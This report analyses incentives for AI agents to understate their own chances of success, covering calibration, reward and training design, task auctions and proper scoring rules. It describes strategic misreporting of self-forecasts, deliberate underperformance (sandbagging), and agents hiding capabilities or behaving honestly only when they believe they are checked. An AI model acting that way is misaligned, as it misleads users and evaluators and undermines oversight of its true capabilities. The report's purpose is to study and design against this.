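# Incentives for AI agents to understate their own chances of success

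## What is a lowballed self-forecast?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps, such as reading files, running commands and editing code. Before it starts, a user can ask how likely it is to succeed. Suppose a coding agent fixes 80% of the bugs in a certain class but, when asked, gives itself a 50% chance of fixing each one. For every 100 such bugs, its manager expects about 50 fixes, gets about 80, and praises the agent for exceeding expectations. If that praise affects how developers train the agent or which agent they keep, the low forecast gives the agent an advantage that an accurate one would not.

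A *self-forecast* is an agent's stated probability that it will succeed at a task, given before or during the attempt. An agent *lowballs* when it states a probability below its own best estimate because it benefits from the lower figure. A low self-forecast alone doesn't show lowballing, since the agent may believe it. Most agents that researchers have tested overstate their chances, but an agent has an incentive to lowball whenever people judge it against its own prediction.

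### Before, during and after the attempt

The timing of a forecast affects what the agent knows and how a user can use the estimate. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a separate copy of the same model forecast success before, during and after attempts at 100 software tasks. Before the attempt, the forecaster could read the task and the code but could not run or change anything. During the attempt, it saw the work so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch. The early estimate helps a user decide whether to start, the middle ones whether to stop, and the late one whether to accept the result or send it to a human reviewer.

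*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) calls an agent's confidence before a task "in-advance" and its confidence afterwards "after-the-fact". The difference matters for lowballing because an agent that forecasts in advance sets a target and still controls how hard it tries to meet it, whereas after the work is finished it can only comment on it.

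In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) asks the agent at every step for the probability that the whole attempt will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. Asking whether the current step is correct would be less useful, because a long task usually has many valid routes and several next moves may be fine.

### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is how closely an agent's stated probabilities match how often it succeeds. If an agent is well calibrated, it succeeds at about 70% of the tasks that it forecasts at 70%. *Discrimination* is how well the forecasts separate tasks that will succeed from those that will fail. An agent can have either without the other. In the table, three imaginary agents attempt the same ten tasks and get the same results, eight successes and two failures.

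| Task | Result | Flat agent | Low agent | Sharp agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | solved | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | solved | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| 3 | solved | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| 4 | solved | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| 5 | solved | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| 6 | solved | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 7 | solved | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 8 | solved | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 9 | failed | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 10 | failed | 80% | 40% | 60% |

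The flat agent is perfectly calibrated, since it forecasts 80% and solves 80% of its tasks, but its forecasts don't show which tasks it is more likely to fail. The low agent's forecasts do, because both of its failures were among the tasks it marked 40%. But it solved all five of its 60% tasks and three of its five 40% tasks, so both figures are too low. Its forecasts average 50%, like those of the agent in the opening example. The sharp agent is calibrated and also discriminates between likely successes and likely failures.

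The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. The table contains 16 pairs of one solved and one failed task. The low agent's forecast is higher for the solved task in ten pairs and tied in six, so its AUROC is 13/16, or 0.81. The sharp agent also gets 0.81. The flat agent's forecasts tie in every pair, so it gets 0.5, which is chance. An agent can therefore lower all its forecasts without changing its AUROC, as long as it keeps them in the same order, so detecting lowballing requires checking calibration.

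In practice, ten tasks are too few to judge whether a forecast was too low, because an agent with a true success rate of 50% would still solve eight or more in about one in eighteen sets of ten. A predictor can also distinguish successful from failed attempts while they are under way without using the agent's confidence. In Hathidara's recorded runs, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached an AUROC of about 0.8 in each of three test environments.

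Whether a forecast is too high or too low also depends on the agent that makes it. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave the same command-line task to a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and to the much stronger GLM-5.2. Both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved the task in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

### Four things that look alike

*Underconfidence* is a self-forecast below the true success rate, whatever the cause. Lowballing normally produces it, but honest error can too. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish an agent's belief *q* from the report *r* it submits, which is all that others see. In the opening example, the lowballing agent has a *q* of 80% and an *r* of 50%. An honestly underconfident agent has 50% for both because it misjudges its own chances. Kaddour and colleagues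 saw something like honest underconfidence in Claude Opus 4.5. Three quarters of the way through its attempts, its average forecast had fallen to 17%, although 27% of the attempts succeeded and nothing in the experiment rewarded a low forecast.

It is unclear whether a language model has a *q*, but there is some evidence that it has something close enough. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compared ways of predicting an agent's success. Methods that read the model's internal representations gave the best predictions in all nine combinations of model and environment, ahead of methods based on its output probabilities. Information about success can therefore exist inside a model without reaching its output. This does not show that the model forms a settled private estimate and then understates it.

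*Deliberate underperformance* means doing worse at a task than one could, on purpose. The agent must be able to do better under the same conditions, and the failure must serve some end. It is especially hard to detect when combined with a low forecast. If an agent can solve eight of ten tasks but forecasts a 50% success rate and deliberately fails three of the eight, its results match its forecast exactly. Researchers often call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, though the word also covers denying an ability in words. Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* describes an incident that may show both. A tester asked an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, running on a computer with a web browser, to find photos of the tester online. The model replied that it had no internet access. When the tester asked what would happen if it clicked on Firefox, it clicked on the text editor next to it, although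 other copies had hit the right icon nearly every time. The click may have been a mistake, and Anthropic makes no strong claim about why its models behave this way.

Cautious wording also differs from a lowballed forecast. "I may not get this right" contains no probability, so nobody can check its calibration. An agent could say it whatever its actual estimate, and may only be following a norm of tone. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the harm of errors. A model that learns to do this well will hedge even on tasks it nearly always completes. If a listener interprets "may not" as a 50% chance of success, the listener is making the low forecast, not the agent.

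### What people use self-forecasts for

One use of self-forecasts is routing, in which a cheap model tries every case and hands those it is unsure of to a stronger, more expensive one. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, simulated this on 2,100 judgements of students' mathematical reasoning, with each small model stating its confidence alongside its judgement. Claude Haiku 4.5 handed over 7% of the cases, which cut costs by 76% compared with using the large model for all of them. GPT-5.4-nano, whose confidence was about six points below its accuracy, handed over 47% and cut costs by 49%.

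Burleigh attributes the high rate to underconfidence, but that is probably only part of the explanation. Burleigh chose each threshold after seeing the model's own figures, so if the model had understated every forecast by the same amount, the threshold would have dropped by that amount too. GPT-5.4-nano's forecasts also separated successes from failures less well than Haiku's, and the gap in performance between it and the larger model in its family was wider. When a firm fixes its threshold in advance, the threshold doesn't adjust to understated forecasts, so a forecast lowballed below it sends easy work to the expensive model.

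The same logic applies to deciding when to call a human. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) shows that an agent should call for help when its probability of being right falls below 1 − (labour cost ÷ error cost). If a human check costs $10 and an uncaught error costs $40, the threshold is 75%. The agent from the opening example should go ahead, because its errors cost $8 per task on average (20% of $40). If it acts on its stated 50%, it calls the human and the firm pays $10. *Act or Escalate?* also proves that, with the threshold fixed at its best value, expected cost rises with the size of a constant bias, whether the agent overstates or understates its chances.

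Agents can also use forecasts to accept or decline work. Barkan and colleagues offered models coding contracts that paid $1 for success and took away $1 for failure. Such a contract is worth 60 cents on average at an 80% success rate, but an agent or dispatcher who believes the rate is 50% expects to gain nothing and has no reason to take it. The models' choices roughly matched their stated probabilities, which suggests that forecast errors affect their decisions. Some systems let agents bid for tasks by stating their confidence. A lowballing agent loses the job in these systems, perhaps to a less able rival, so agents have an incentive to exaggerate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises adding each agent's track record to its bid.

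Finally, people may use self-forecasts to judge what a system can do, particularly when a task is too long, expensive or dangerous to run many times. Developers choose safeguards partly by measuring capabilities, and Anthropic warns that a model that hides its capabilities may lead them to underestimate the danger and deploy it without appropriate protection. This harm is harder to measure in money, and to notice, than spending on needless human checks. An evaluator who believes an understated forecast of a dangerous ability may not discover the error until someone uses that ability.

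### How training can teach lowballing without intent

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it make many attempts, giving each a numerical reward, and making the behaviour that led to higher rewards more likely. Suppose that developers reward the coding agent for beating its forecast. The reward is 1 for a solved task or 0 for a failed one, minus the probability the agent stated. Models choose their words with some randomness, so half the attempts in a batch might begin with "80%" and half with "50%". The agent solves 80% of the tasks either way, so the average reward is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 for the "80%" attempts and 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for the "50%" attempts. The training algorithm compares each attempt with the batch average of 0.15 and adjusts the network to make "50%" more likely and "80%" less likely. Later, some attempts will happen to begin with "40%" and receive a higher average reward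 than those that begin with "50%". Over many rounds, the forecast falls towards zero while the agent's coding ability stays the same.

The agent never needs to know that a reward exists. Reward changes the network during training, and the resulting network need not pursue reward or even represent it. Alex Turner makes this general point in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, where he argues against expecting very capable trained models to be reward optimisers.

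Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found a related behavior on single questions rather than long tasks. They rewarded small language models both for correct answers and for accurate confidence. Under some reward formulas, a certain failure with zero confidence earned more reward than a real attempt at a hard question. One model learned to answer "Unknown" with confidence 0. On a set of questions with some of the source documents missing, the model trained with one of these formulas got about 10% of the hard questions right, compared with 21% when the researchers rewarded correctness alone. Its accuracy on the easy questions fell proportionally less, from 63% to 53%. The reward formula is enough to explain this behavior, even though it looks like a decision to give up.

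A learned habit of this kind still counts as lowballing if the network retains a higher internal estimate, since the agent gives the low figure because training rewarded it. If training has lowered the internal estimate too, the agent is merely underconfident. Lowballing is strategic when the agent gives a low figure because it has worked out, in the situation at hand, that doing so will be to its advantage. Changing the incentive can help distinguish a strategy from a habit. If the agent is told that only confident bidders get the job, a strategist will raise its figure, while an agent with a fixed habit will keep saying "50%". Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test in which they held the evidence fixed and changed only the announced incentive. When selection depended on confidence, reports rose by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1 compared with a neutral repeat of the question. That looks more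 like strategy than a fixed habit, although a model could also have learned from human writing to talk itself up when a job is at stake.

The distinction matters in practice. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. An agent that lowballs out of habit will probably also do so in front of an evaluator, who can have it attempt the task repeatedly and compare its success rate with its forecast. An agent that lowballs strategically may forecast accurately whenever it believes someone is checking.

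## Which ways of judging an agent reward a low forecast?

When people judge an agent against its own prediction, the exact rule determines how low it should forecast to be judged most favorably. Below, *p* is the agent's true chance of success and *r*, as before, is the forecast it reports. Derivations without a cited source are original to this report.

### Outcome minus forecast

The simplest rule is the one from the earlier training example, where the reward is the outcome minus the forecast. If an agent with probability *p* of success forecasts *r*, its average reward is *p* − *r*, which is highest at a forecast of zero whatever the agent's ability. A forecast of zero is also best if the agent is rewarded only for beating its forecast. The reward is then 1 − *r* for success and zero for failure, which averages *p*(1 − *r*).

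Scoring an agent by its result (1 for success, 0 for failure) minus its forecast misleads anyone who uses the scores to compare agents. An agent that solves 90% of its tasks and forecasts 90% averages 0, while one that solves 30% and forecasts 0% averages 0.3. Once every agent has learned to forecast 0%, the ranking is correct again, because each agent's average score is its success rate, but the forecasts no longer carry information. Agents still have a reason to try, because success adds 1 to the score whatever they forecast.

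### A bonus for reaching a self-set target

A manager might instead ask the agent how many of 100 tasks it will solve and pay a bonus if it solves at least that many. Suppose the agent solves each task with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The table shows its chance of reaching various targets and its average bonus under two schemes.

| Forecast | Chance of reaching it | Average bonus, fixed at $100 | Average bonus, $1 per task forecast |
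|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 12.9% | $13 | $11 |
| 80 | 55.9% | $56 | $45 |
| 75 | 91.3% | $91 | $68 |
| 72 | 98.0% | $98 | $71 |
| 70 | 99.4% | $99 | $70 |
| 60 | almost 100% | $100 | $60 |

An agent that honestly forecasts 80 misses the bonus 44% of the time through bad luck alone. Lowering the forecast to 75 removes most of that risk, and lowering it to 70 removes most of the rest. If the bonus is fixed, the agent never loses by going even lower. If the bonus grows with the target, very low forecasts are no longer the best choice, but the best forecast is 72, which is eight fewer than the agent expects to solve.

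The agent lowballs partly to guard against bad luck, so it lowballs less when the bonus covers more tasks. A forecast of 79% over 10,000 tasks is about as safe as one of 70% over 100. The bonus also gives the agent no reason to continue once it has reached its target, and if good results raise its next target, it has a reason to stop.

### Broken promises and pleasant surprises

People who judge an agent informally can react more strongly to a shortfall than to a surplus, even though they may not pay a bonus. Chicago Booth describes experiments on promises by Ayelet Gneezy and Nicholas Epley. In one, 60 students earned money for each puzzle solved, up to 40 puzzles, and each had a partner who promised to solve ten. The researchers had secretly told some partners to solve five, some ten and some fifteen. They concluded that breaking a promise is damaging but that exceeding one may not be worth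 the effort.

A chart in Chicago Booth Review's *Why businesses should work to keep their promises* shows happiness ratings on a scale from −5 to 5. Participants rated a broken promise at about −3 at the time, a kept one at 4 and an exceeded one at 3. If users rated the coding agent the same way, a promise to solve 80 tasks out of 100 would earn it an average rating of about 0.5. A promise of 75 would raise that to 2.5, and a promise of 70 to 3.0. Below 70 the average hardly changes, because the agent is already almost certain to keep its promise. These ratings come from people judging people, so the figures only illustrate the shape of the incentive, which favours a safe promise but not a very low one.

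The incentive to forecast low may be stronger if users treat the forecast as an estimate rather than a promise. Time reports that Gneezy found people gave no extra credit for exceeding a promise, but were happier when a result surpassed their expectations than when it only met them. An agent that says "I will fix 70 of these" may therefore gain nothing more by fixing 80, while one that says "I expect to fix about 70" may please the user by doing so. This gives the second agent a reason to forecast lower than it needs to just to avoid falling short.

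### When the forecast becomes a training baseline

A developer could create the outcome-minus-forecast rule by accident while training a model. In policy-gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning, the algorithm makes each sampled answer more likely in proportion to its score. Using raw scores makes training noisy. If all scores are positive, for example, the algorithm reinforces every answer it samples, and it favors the better ones only on average over many samples. Developers therefore subtract a *baseline*, usually an estimate of the average score on that prompt, to get the *advantage*. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

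Subtracting a baseline doesn't change what the model learns on average, as long as the baseline is the same whichever answer the model samples. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the proof. Let π(*a*) be the probability of answer *a*, *b* the baseline, and ∇ the gradient, which measures how a quantity changes as the network's parameters change.

1. The algorithm multiplies each answer's advantage by ∇ log π(*a*), so the baseline contributes −*b* Σ π(*a*) ∇ log π(*a*) to the average update.
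2. Since π(*a*) ∇ log π(*a*) equals ∇π(*a*), this is −*b* ∇ Σ π(*a*).
3. The probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1. Their sum can't change, so its gradient is zero and the baseline's contribution disappears.

The classic way to get a baseline is to train a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that a critic roughly doubles the memory needed for training, and that when its predictions drift, the advantages drift too. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) doesn't use a critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt and, as *CoRPO* (2025) explains, uses their average reward as the baseline. Including the answer's own reward in that average shrinks the average update, by a quarter in a group of four, but doesn't change its direction.

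A developer who wants to do without a critic might have the agent begin each answer with a forecast of its chance of success, and use that forecast as the baseline. An accurate estimate of the chance of success is a good baseline, but this one is part of the sampled answer. As *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) explains, a baseline that depends on the model's action can't move outside the sum in step 2, so its contribution need not be zero. Here the contribution is −∇E[*r*], where E[*r*] is the average forecast. Training therefore pushes the success rate up and the forecast down, as if the reward were outcome minus forecast.

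For example, suppose an agent with a 50% chance of fixing a bug produces a group of four answers. Two begin with an honest forecast of "50%" and two with "10%". One answer in each pair succeeds.

| Answer | Forecast | Reward | Advantage, group average as baseline | Advantage, own forecast as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 50% | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 10% | 1 | +0.5 | +0.9 |
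| 4 | 10% | 0 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

When the baseline is the group average, the advantages of the two "50%" answers cancel out, as do those of the two "10%" answers, so training doesn't change the forecast. If each answer's own forecast is the baseline instead, the "50%" answers still cancel out, but the "10%" answers have a total advantage of +0.8. Training then makes "10%" more likely, which lowers the probability of "50%". Subtracting the group average as well doesn't fix this, because the totals become −0.4 for "50%" and +0.4 for "10%", which still differ by 0.8.

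*The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the standard correction, adding back the gradient of the baseline's average value. Here that term is ∇E[*r*], which cancels the downward push. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) allows the baseline to depend on the prompt and the text generated so far, which makes a simpler remedy possible. Under this definition, a forecast in the first line is a valid baseline for everything the agent writes after it, but not for the forecast itself. A developer could therefore apply the baseline to updates of the later text and leave it out when updating the forecast.

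### Published rewards for beating an expectation

No published system appears to reward an agent for beating its own stated forecast, so this case is theoretical for now. Some methods and proposals come close, and they show what prevents lowballing.

*Trust the Critic More* (2026) uses a critic that shares its weights with the model being trained. The critic rates how promising a partial answer is, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The rating comes from a separate prompt, so it is not part of the answer that training reinforces. A higher rating also raises the answer's advantage, so any pressure is towards answers that the critic overrates. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) proposes a critic that reasons in words before it gives its estimate. This resembles an agent making a forecast, but the method doesn't reward the critic for making its estimate easy to beat.

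Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define an agent's "happiness" as what it gets minus what it expected, including any change in its outlook. They identify luck and pessimism as the two sources of happiness, and prove that an agent that knows its environment has zero happiness on average. Likewise, an honest forecaster scored on outcome minus forecast averages zero. An agent could stay happy at every step by fixing its estimates below the worst possible result, but Daswani and Leike point out that it would then take no sensible actions. This problem arises because the agent believes its low estimates. An agent that lowballs can avoid it by acting on an accurate estimate and reporting a lower one.

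Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes that agents choose goals by their expected positive surprise, meaning the true value of pursuing a goal minus the agent's own estimate of it. He argues that this is hard to game by self-deception. If an agent rates everything as highly rewarding, its surprise falls to zero, and if it learns more slowly to keep its errors large, it gets less of what it values. Neither argument rules out a deliberately low estimate, but other parts of the proposal protect against one. A learning rule fits the estimate to experience, and the estimate stays fixed, or nearly so, while the agent calculates its surprise. If the agent could choose the estimate, the formula would again be *p* − *r*, which rewards a low estimate. Gershman says the framework is not yet a practical algorithm.

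Learning-progress methods reward improvement or use it to decide what an agent should practise. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) describes one for a language-model agent in a text-based game. A separately trained estimator learns from recent successes and failures to predict the agent's chance of reaching each goal. The system then favours the goals for which that prediction has changed most. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, so it gains nothing by beating the estimate. If a designer instead rewarded the agent for its progress and let it report its own starting level, the agent would have a reason to understate that level.

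### When a high forecast wins the work

Agents have an incentive to overstate their chances when people use forecasts to decide who gets a task. In *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty*, Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2013) imagine a buyer who asks several carriers how likely they are to deliver an object. The buyer chooses the carrier with the highest figure and pays it a fixed sum on delivery. If an attempt costs nothing, every carrier reports 100%.

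Their solution also subtracts a forecast from the outcome, but it uses the runner-up's forecast instead of the winner's. Suppose a task is worth $100, the winner has an 80% chance of success and the runner-up reports 60%. The winner receives $40 if it succeeds and pays $60 if it fails, so it earns $20 on average. Lowering its own forecast can't increase this payment and might lose it the job. Overclaiming doesn't help either. If the runner-up had reported 90%, the same agent could win only by exaggerating, and it would then lose $10 on average. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (2014) considers a similar problem, in which contractors privately know both their costs and their chances of success.

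Without such a payment rule, choosing the most confident agent can be worse than choosing at random. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated ten agents, three of which overstated their quality by 0.35 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing by claimed quality gave an average output quality of 0.55, compared with 0.68 for random choice and 0.95 for choosing by true quality. When Prakash varied the number of agents, how many exaggerated and by how much, choosing by claimed quality did worse than random choice in only 10 of 36 configurations.

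An understated forecast can also lose an agent work in an auction that doesn't reward exaggeration. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models to forecast their success and token use on 93 software tasks, then calculated the lowest price at which each model should accept each task. A failure cost $2, and the buyer's highest acceptable price varied randomly between $0 and $1. Leaving aside the cost of running the model, an agent that forecasts a 93% chance of success expects to break even at about 15 cents. One that forecasts 63% needs about $1.16, which is more than the buyer will ever pay, so it never gets the task. Gemini 3 Pro's average forecast was roughly 93% and GPT-5.2's was roughly 63%, although both solved 80.6% of the tasks. Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%. The models gave their forecasts before the simulation and outside any auction, so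 the gap shows the effect of a low forecast, not how models bid strategically.

*Agora* (2026) allocates tasks among language-model agents by auction. It turns each agent's calibrated confidence into a bid and subtracts a penalty for cost and delay, so higher confidence helps an agent win. The formula reduces the effect of small differences in confidence near 100%.

A penalty for inaccurate forecasts limits exaggeration but need not prevent it. Zhou and colleagues consider an agent that must overstate its chances by *d* to be selected. Selection is worth *b* to the agent, and a squared-error penalty with weight η reduces its payoff by η*d*² on average, so the agent gains by overclaiming whenever *b* > η*d*². For example, if η is 1 and an agent with an 80% chance faces a cutoff of 90%, it gains by overclaiming if selection is worth more than 0.01. Similarly, an agent that gains *b* by getting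 below a cutoff benefits from understating its chances by *d* under the same condition.

Reputation is another possible restraint. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who pays an agent a fee for every task she delegates, whether or not it succeeds, and who doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic. The paper proves that a strategic agent will not always report honestly in equilibrium, because if the user trusted every confident report, she would blame failures on bad luck and the agent could bluff without harming its reputation. When one failure would lose her trust, the agent weighs today's fee against the next. If it then has a 20% chance of success on hard tasks, it bluffs on all of them once it values today's fee at more than 80% of the next one.

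The same model gives agents a different reason to understate their chances. The user sees an agent's result only if she delegates, so an agent that expects to fail can protect its record by discouraging her from delegating. But an agent with a good chance of success benefits from hiding it only if the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign about the agent as a high one. Arghal and colleagues show that she does so only if she believes honest agents are a minority.

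### Where the two pressures balance

An agent may need a high forecast to get a task and a low one to look good afterwards. Suppose that the coding agent competes with a rival whose forecast is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. The higher forecast wins, so the agent's chance of winning is *r*. If it wins, it receives a fee *f*, plus its outcome minus its forecast. If it loses, it receives nothing. Its average reward is

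*r* × (*f* + *p* − *r*).

The best forecast is *r* = (*p* + *f*)/2, halfway between the agent's true chance of success *p* and the fee *f*, up to a maximum of 100%.

| Fee | Best forecast if *p* is 80% | Best forecast if *p* is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 30% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 60% |
| 1.2 | 100% | 80% |

Even with no fee, the best forecast is above zero, because an agent that forecasts 0% never gets to work. With a fee of 0.2, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time does best by forecasting 50%. An honest forecast is best only when the fee equals the agent's chance of success, so no single fee makes a stronger and a weaker agent both honest. A fee of 0.8 makes the 80% agent honest but leads an agent that succeeds 40% of the time to overstate its chances by 20 points. If the fee is 0.4, the weaker agent is honest and the stronger one understates its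 chances by 20 points.

In Fradkin and Krishnan's task market, a high forecast helps a model win a task but increases its penalty if it fails. Each model states a price and a chance of success, and the operator gives the task to the model with the highest score. Above 25%, a higher stated chance raises the score, provided that the model asks for less than the task is worth. The penalty for failure is ρ × 90 × (0.5 + *r*) credits, where 90 is the value of the task, *r* is the stated chance and ρ is a constant. For a model with a true chance of 80%, each extra ten points of stated confidence adds 1.8ρ credits to the average penalty. If its price is fixed, its best forecast is therefore the lowest one that still wins. Fradkin and Krishnan note that this formula increases the penalty for overconfident bidders who fail. But it also increases the penalty for a model whose high forecast is accurate.

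## Do proper scoring rules make honesty pay?

In the task market described above, a more confident agent gets a larger penalty when it fails but no larger reward when it succeeds. A *proper scoring rule* scores successes as well as failures, and balances the two so that a forecaster gets its best average score by reporting what it believes. If every other report gives a worse average, the rule is *strictly* proper.

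A scoring rule can reward accuracy without being proper. Suppose an agent's score is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred, so a forecast of 80% scores 0.8 after a success and 0.2 after a failure. An agent with an 80% chance of success averages 0.68 if it forecasts 80%, but 0.80 if it forecasts 100%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) introduces proper scoring rules as the remedy for rules that give forecasters an incentive to lie.

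### Three proper rules and a proof

As before, *p* is the agent's true chance of success and *r* is its forecast. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. It is a loss, so lower is better. The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the actual outcome, which is ln *r* after a success and ln(1 − *r*) after a failure. The *spherical score* is that same probability divided by √(*r*² + (1 − *r*)²). For the last two, higher is better.

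The Brier loss is (1 − *r*)² after a success and *r*² after a failure, so its average is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *r*² − 2*pr* + *p* = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecast doesn't affect the second term. The first term is zero when *r* = *p* and positive otherwise, so the honest forecast has the smallest average loss. The table shows the averages for an agent with an 80% chance of success.

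| Forecast | Brier loss | Logarithmic score | Spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.16 | −0.50 | 0.82 |
| 100% | 0.20 | −∞ | 0.80 |

A forecast of 80% scores best under all three rules, but they penalise overconfidence very differently. A forecaster who says 100% and fails once has an infinitely bad logarithmic score.

*Eliciting Beliefs* (Armantier and Treich, 2010) gives a short proof that covers every proper rule for two outcomes. Each rule corresponds to a curve *g* that bends upwards. When the agent forecasts *r*, its average score is *g*(*r*) + (*p* − *r*)*g*′(*r*), which is the height at *p* of the straight line that touches the curve at *r*. This line lies below the curve everywhere except where it touches, so the agent scores best by forecasting *p*.

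The curve also shows an honest forecaster's expected score. Under the Brier rule, its average loss on a task with success probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when the chance of success is 50% and 0.09 when it is 90% or 10%. Predictable tasks give better scores, which is harmless as long as the forecaster can't influence how predictable its tasks are.

The proof assumes that the forecaster cares only about its average score and that its forecast does not change the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) notes that McCarthy stated the second assumption explicitly in 1956 and that most later work has kept it. Both assumptions can fail when an agent forecasts the result of its own work.

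### When a low forecast pays on the side

An *outside stake* is anything the forecaster gains or loses from the forecast itself, apart from its score for accuracy. Suppose that the coding agent loses λ in praise for each unit of forecast, so that forecasting 100% instead of 0% costs it λ. If it also pays the Brier loss, its average reward is

−(*r* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*) − λ*r*.

The slope of this expression with respect to *r* is −2(*r* − *p*) − λ, which is zero at *r* = *p* − λ/2. With *p* = 0.8 and λ = 0.2, the best forecast is 70%. The agent loses 0.01 in accuracy compared with an honest forecast of 80%, but gains 0.02 from the stake. If λ/2 is larger than *p*, the best forecast is 0%.

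The agent gains by understating its chances because the expected Brier loss is nearly flat around the true probability. Halving the understatement halves the agent's gain but quarters the expected penalty, so a small enough understatement always increases its expected reward. Giving accuracy more weight reduces the best understatement but doesn't eliminate it. If developers multiply the Brier loss by *W*, the agent understates its chances by λ/(2*W*). To keep this within a tolerance δ, they need a *W* of at least λ/(2δ). For λ = 0.2 and a tolerance of one percentage point, *W* must be at least 10.

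The outcome-minus-forecast rule has λ = 1, since each extra point of forecast lowers the agent's reward by one point. For an agent with an 80% chance of success, adding a Brier loss with a weight of 1 raises the best forecast from 0% to 30%. Raising it to 79% takes a weight of 50. The penalty for a confident forecast that turns out wrong can then be 50 times the reward for solving a task. An agent that can fail on purpose does better to forecast 0% and fail, which earns 0, than to forecast 79% and try, which earns about −8 on average.

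The amount of understatement also depends on the scoring rule. With a logarithmic score of weight 1, the best forecast satisfies *p* − *r* = λ*r*(1 − *r*), so for λ = 0.2 the agent with an 80% chance forecasts 76%, compared with 70% under the Brier rule. The difference between the rules is larger near certainty, where the logarithmic penalty for errors is steeper. An agent with a 95% chance forecasts 94% under the logarithmic rule and 85% under the Brier rule.

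Outside stakes often come from a decision that depends on the forecast. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, describes a mayor who plans to hold a ceremony in the park but will hire a banquet hall if rain is likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor hires it. Like the agent that exaggerates to get past a selection cutoff, the forecaster gains by lying whenever the kickback is worth more to him than the accuracy score he gives up.

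Boutilier's solution is to pay the forecaster an amount that, added to his outside stake, gives a proper score. The mayor could deduct the value of the kickback whenever she hires the hall, or pay the forecaster the same amount whenever she chooses the park. He then gains nothing by swaying her decision. Likewise, a developer who knows λ could add λ*r* to the agent's reward to cancel its loss from forecasting high.

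This requires knowing the stake. If the developer estimates λ at 0.2 but it is actually 0.25, the agent still understates its chances by 2.5 percentage points under a Brier loss of weight 1. Boutilier proves general limits on how far a forecaster will misreport when the decision maker knows the forecaster's interests only roughly. The limits are tighter when the total score curves more sharply, and the sharp curvature is needed only near the forecasts at which the decision changes.

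### Risk aversion pulls forecasts towards one half

Even without an outside stake, a forecaster may care about the spread of its scores as well as their average. Under the Brier rule, a forecast of 80% is penalized 0.04 after a success and 0.64 after a failure, while a forecast of 50% is always penalized 0.25. A risk-averse forecaster will accept a somewhat worse average to narrow that spread by forecasting closer to 50%.

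Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove that for two outcomes such a forecaster reports a figure between its belief and 50%, and that more risk aversion brings the report closer to 50%. Their result holds for a broad class of proper rules that treat the two outcomes alike, including the three above. They also derive an exact formula for one common model of risk aversion and a logarithmic score:

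*r* = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^(1/(1 + α*b*))).

Here α measures risk aversion and *b* is the size of the payments. If α*b* = 1, a forecaster who believes the chance is 80% reports 67%, and one who believes it is 20% reports 33%. Risk aversion therefore lowers high forecasts and raises low ones, whereas an outside stake in a low forecast lowers both.

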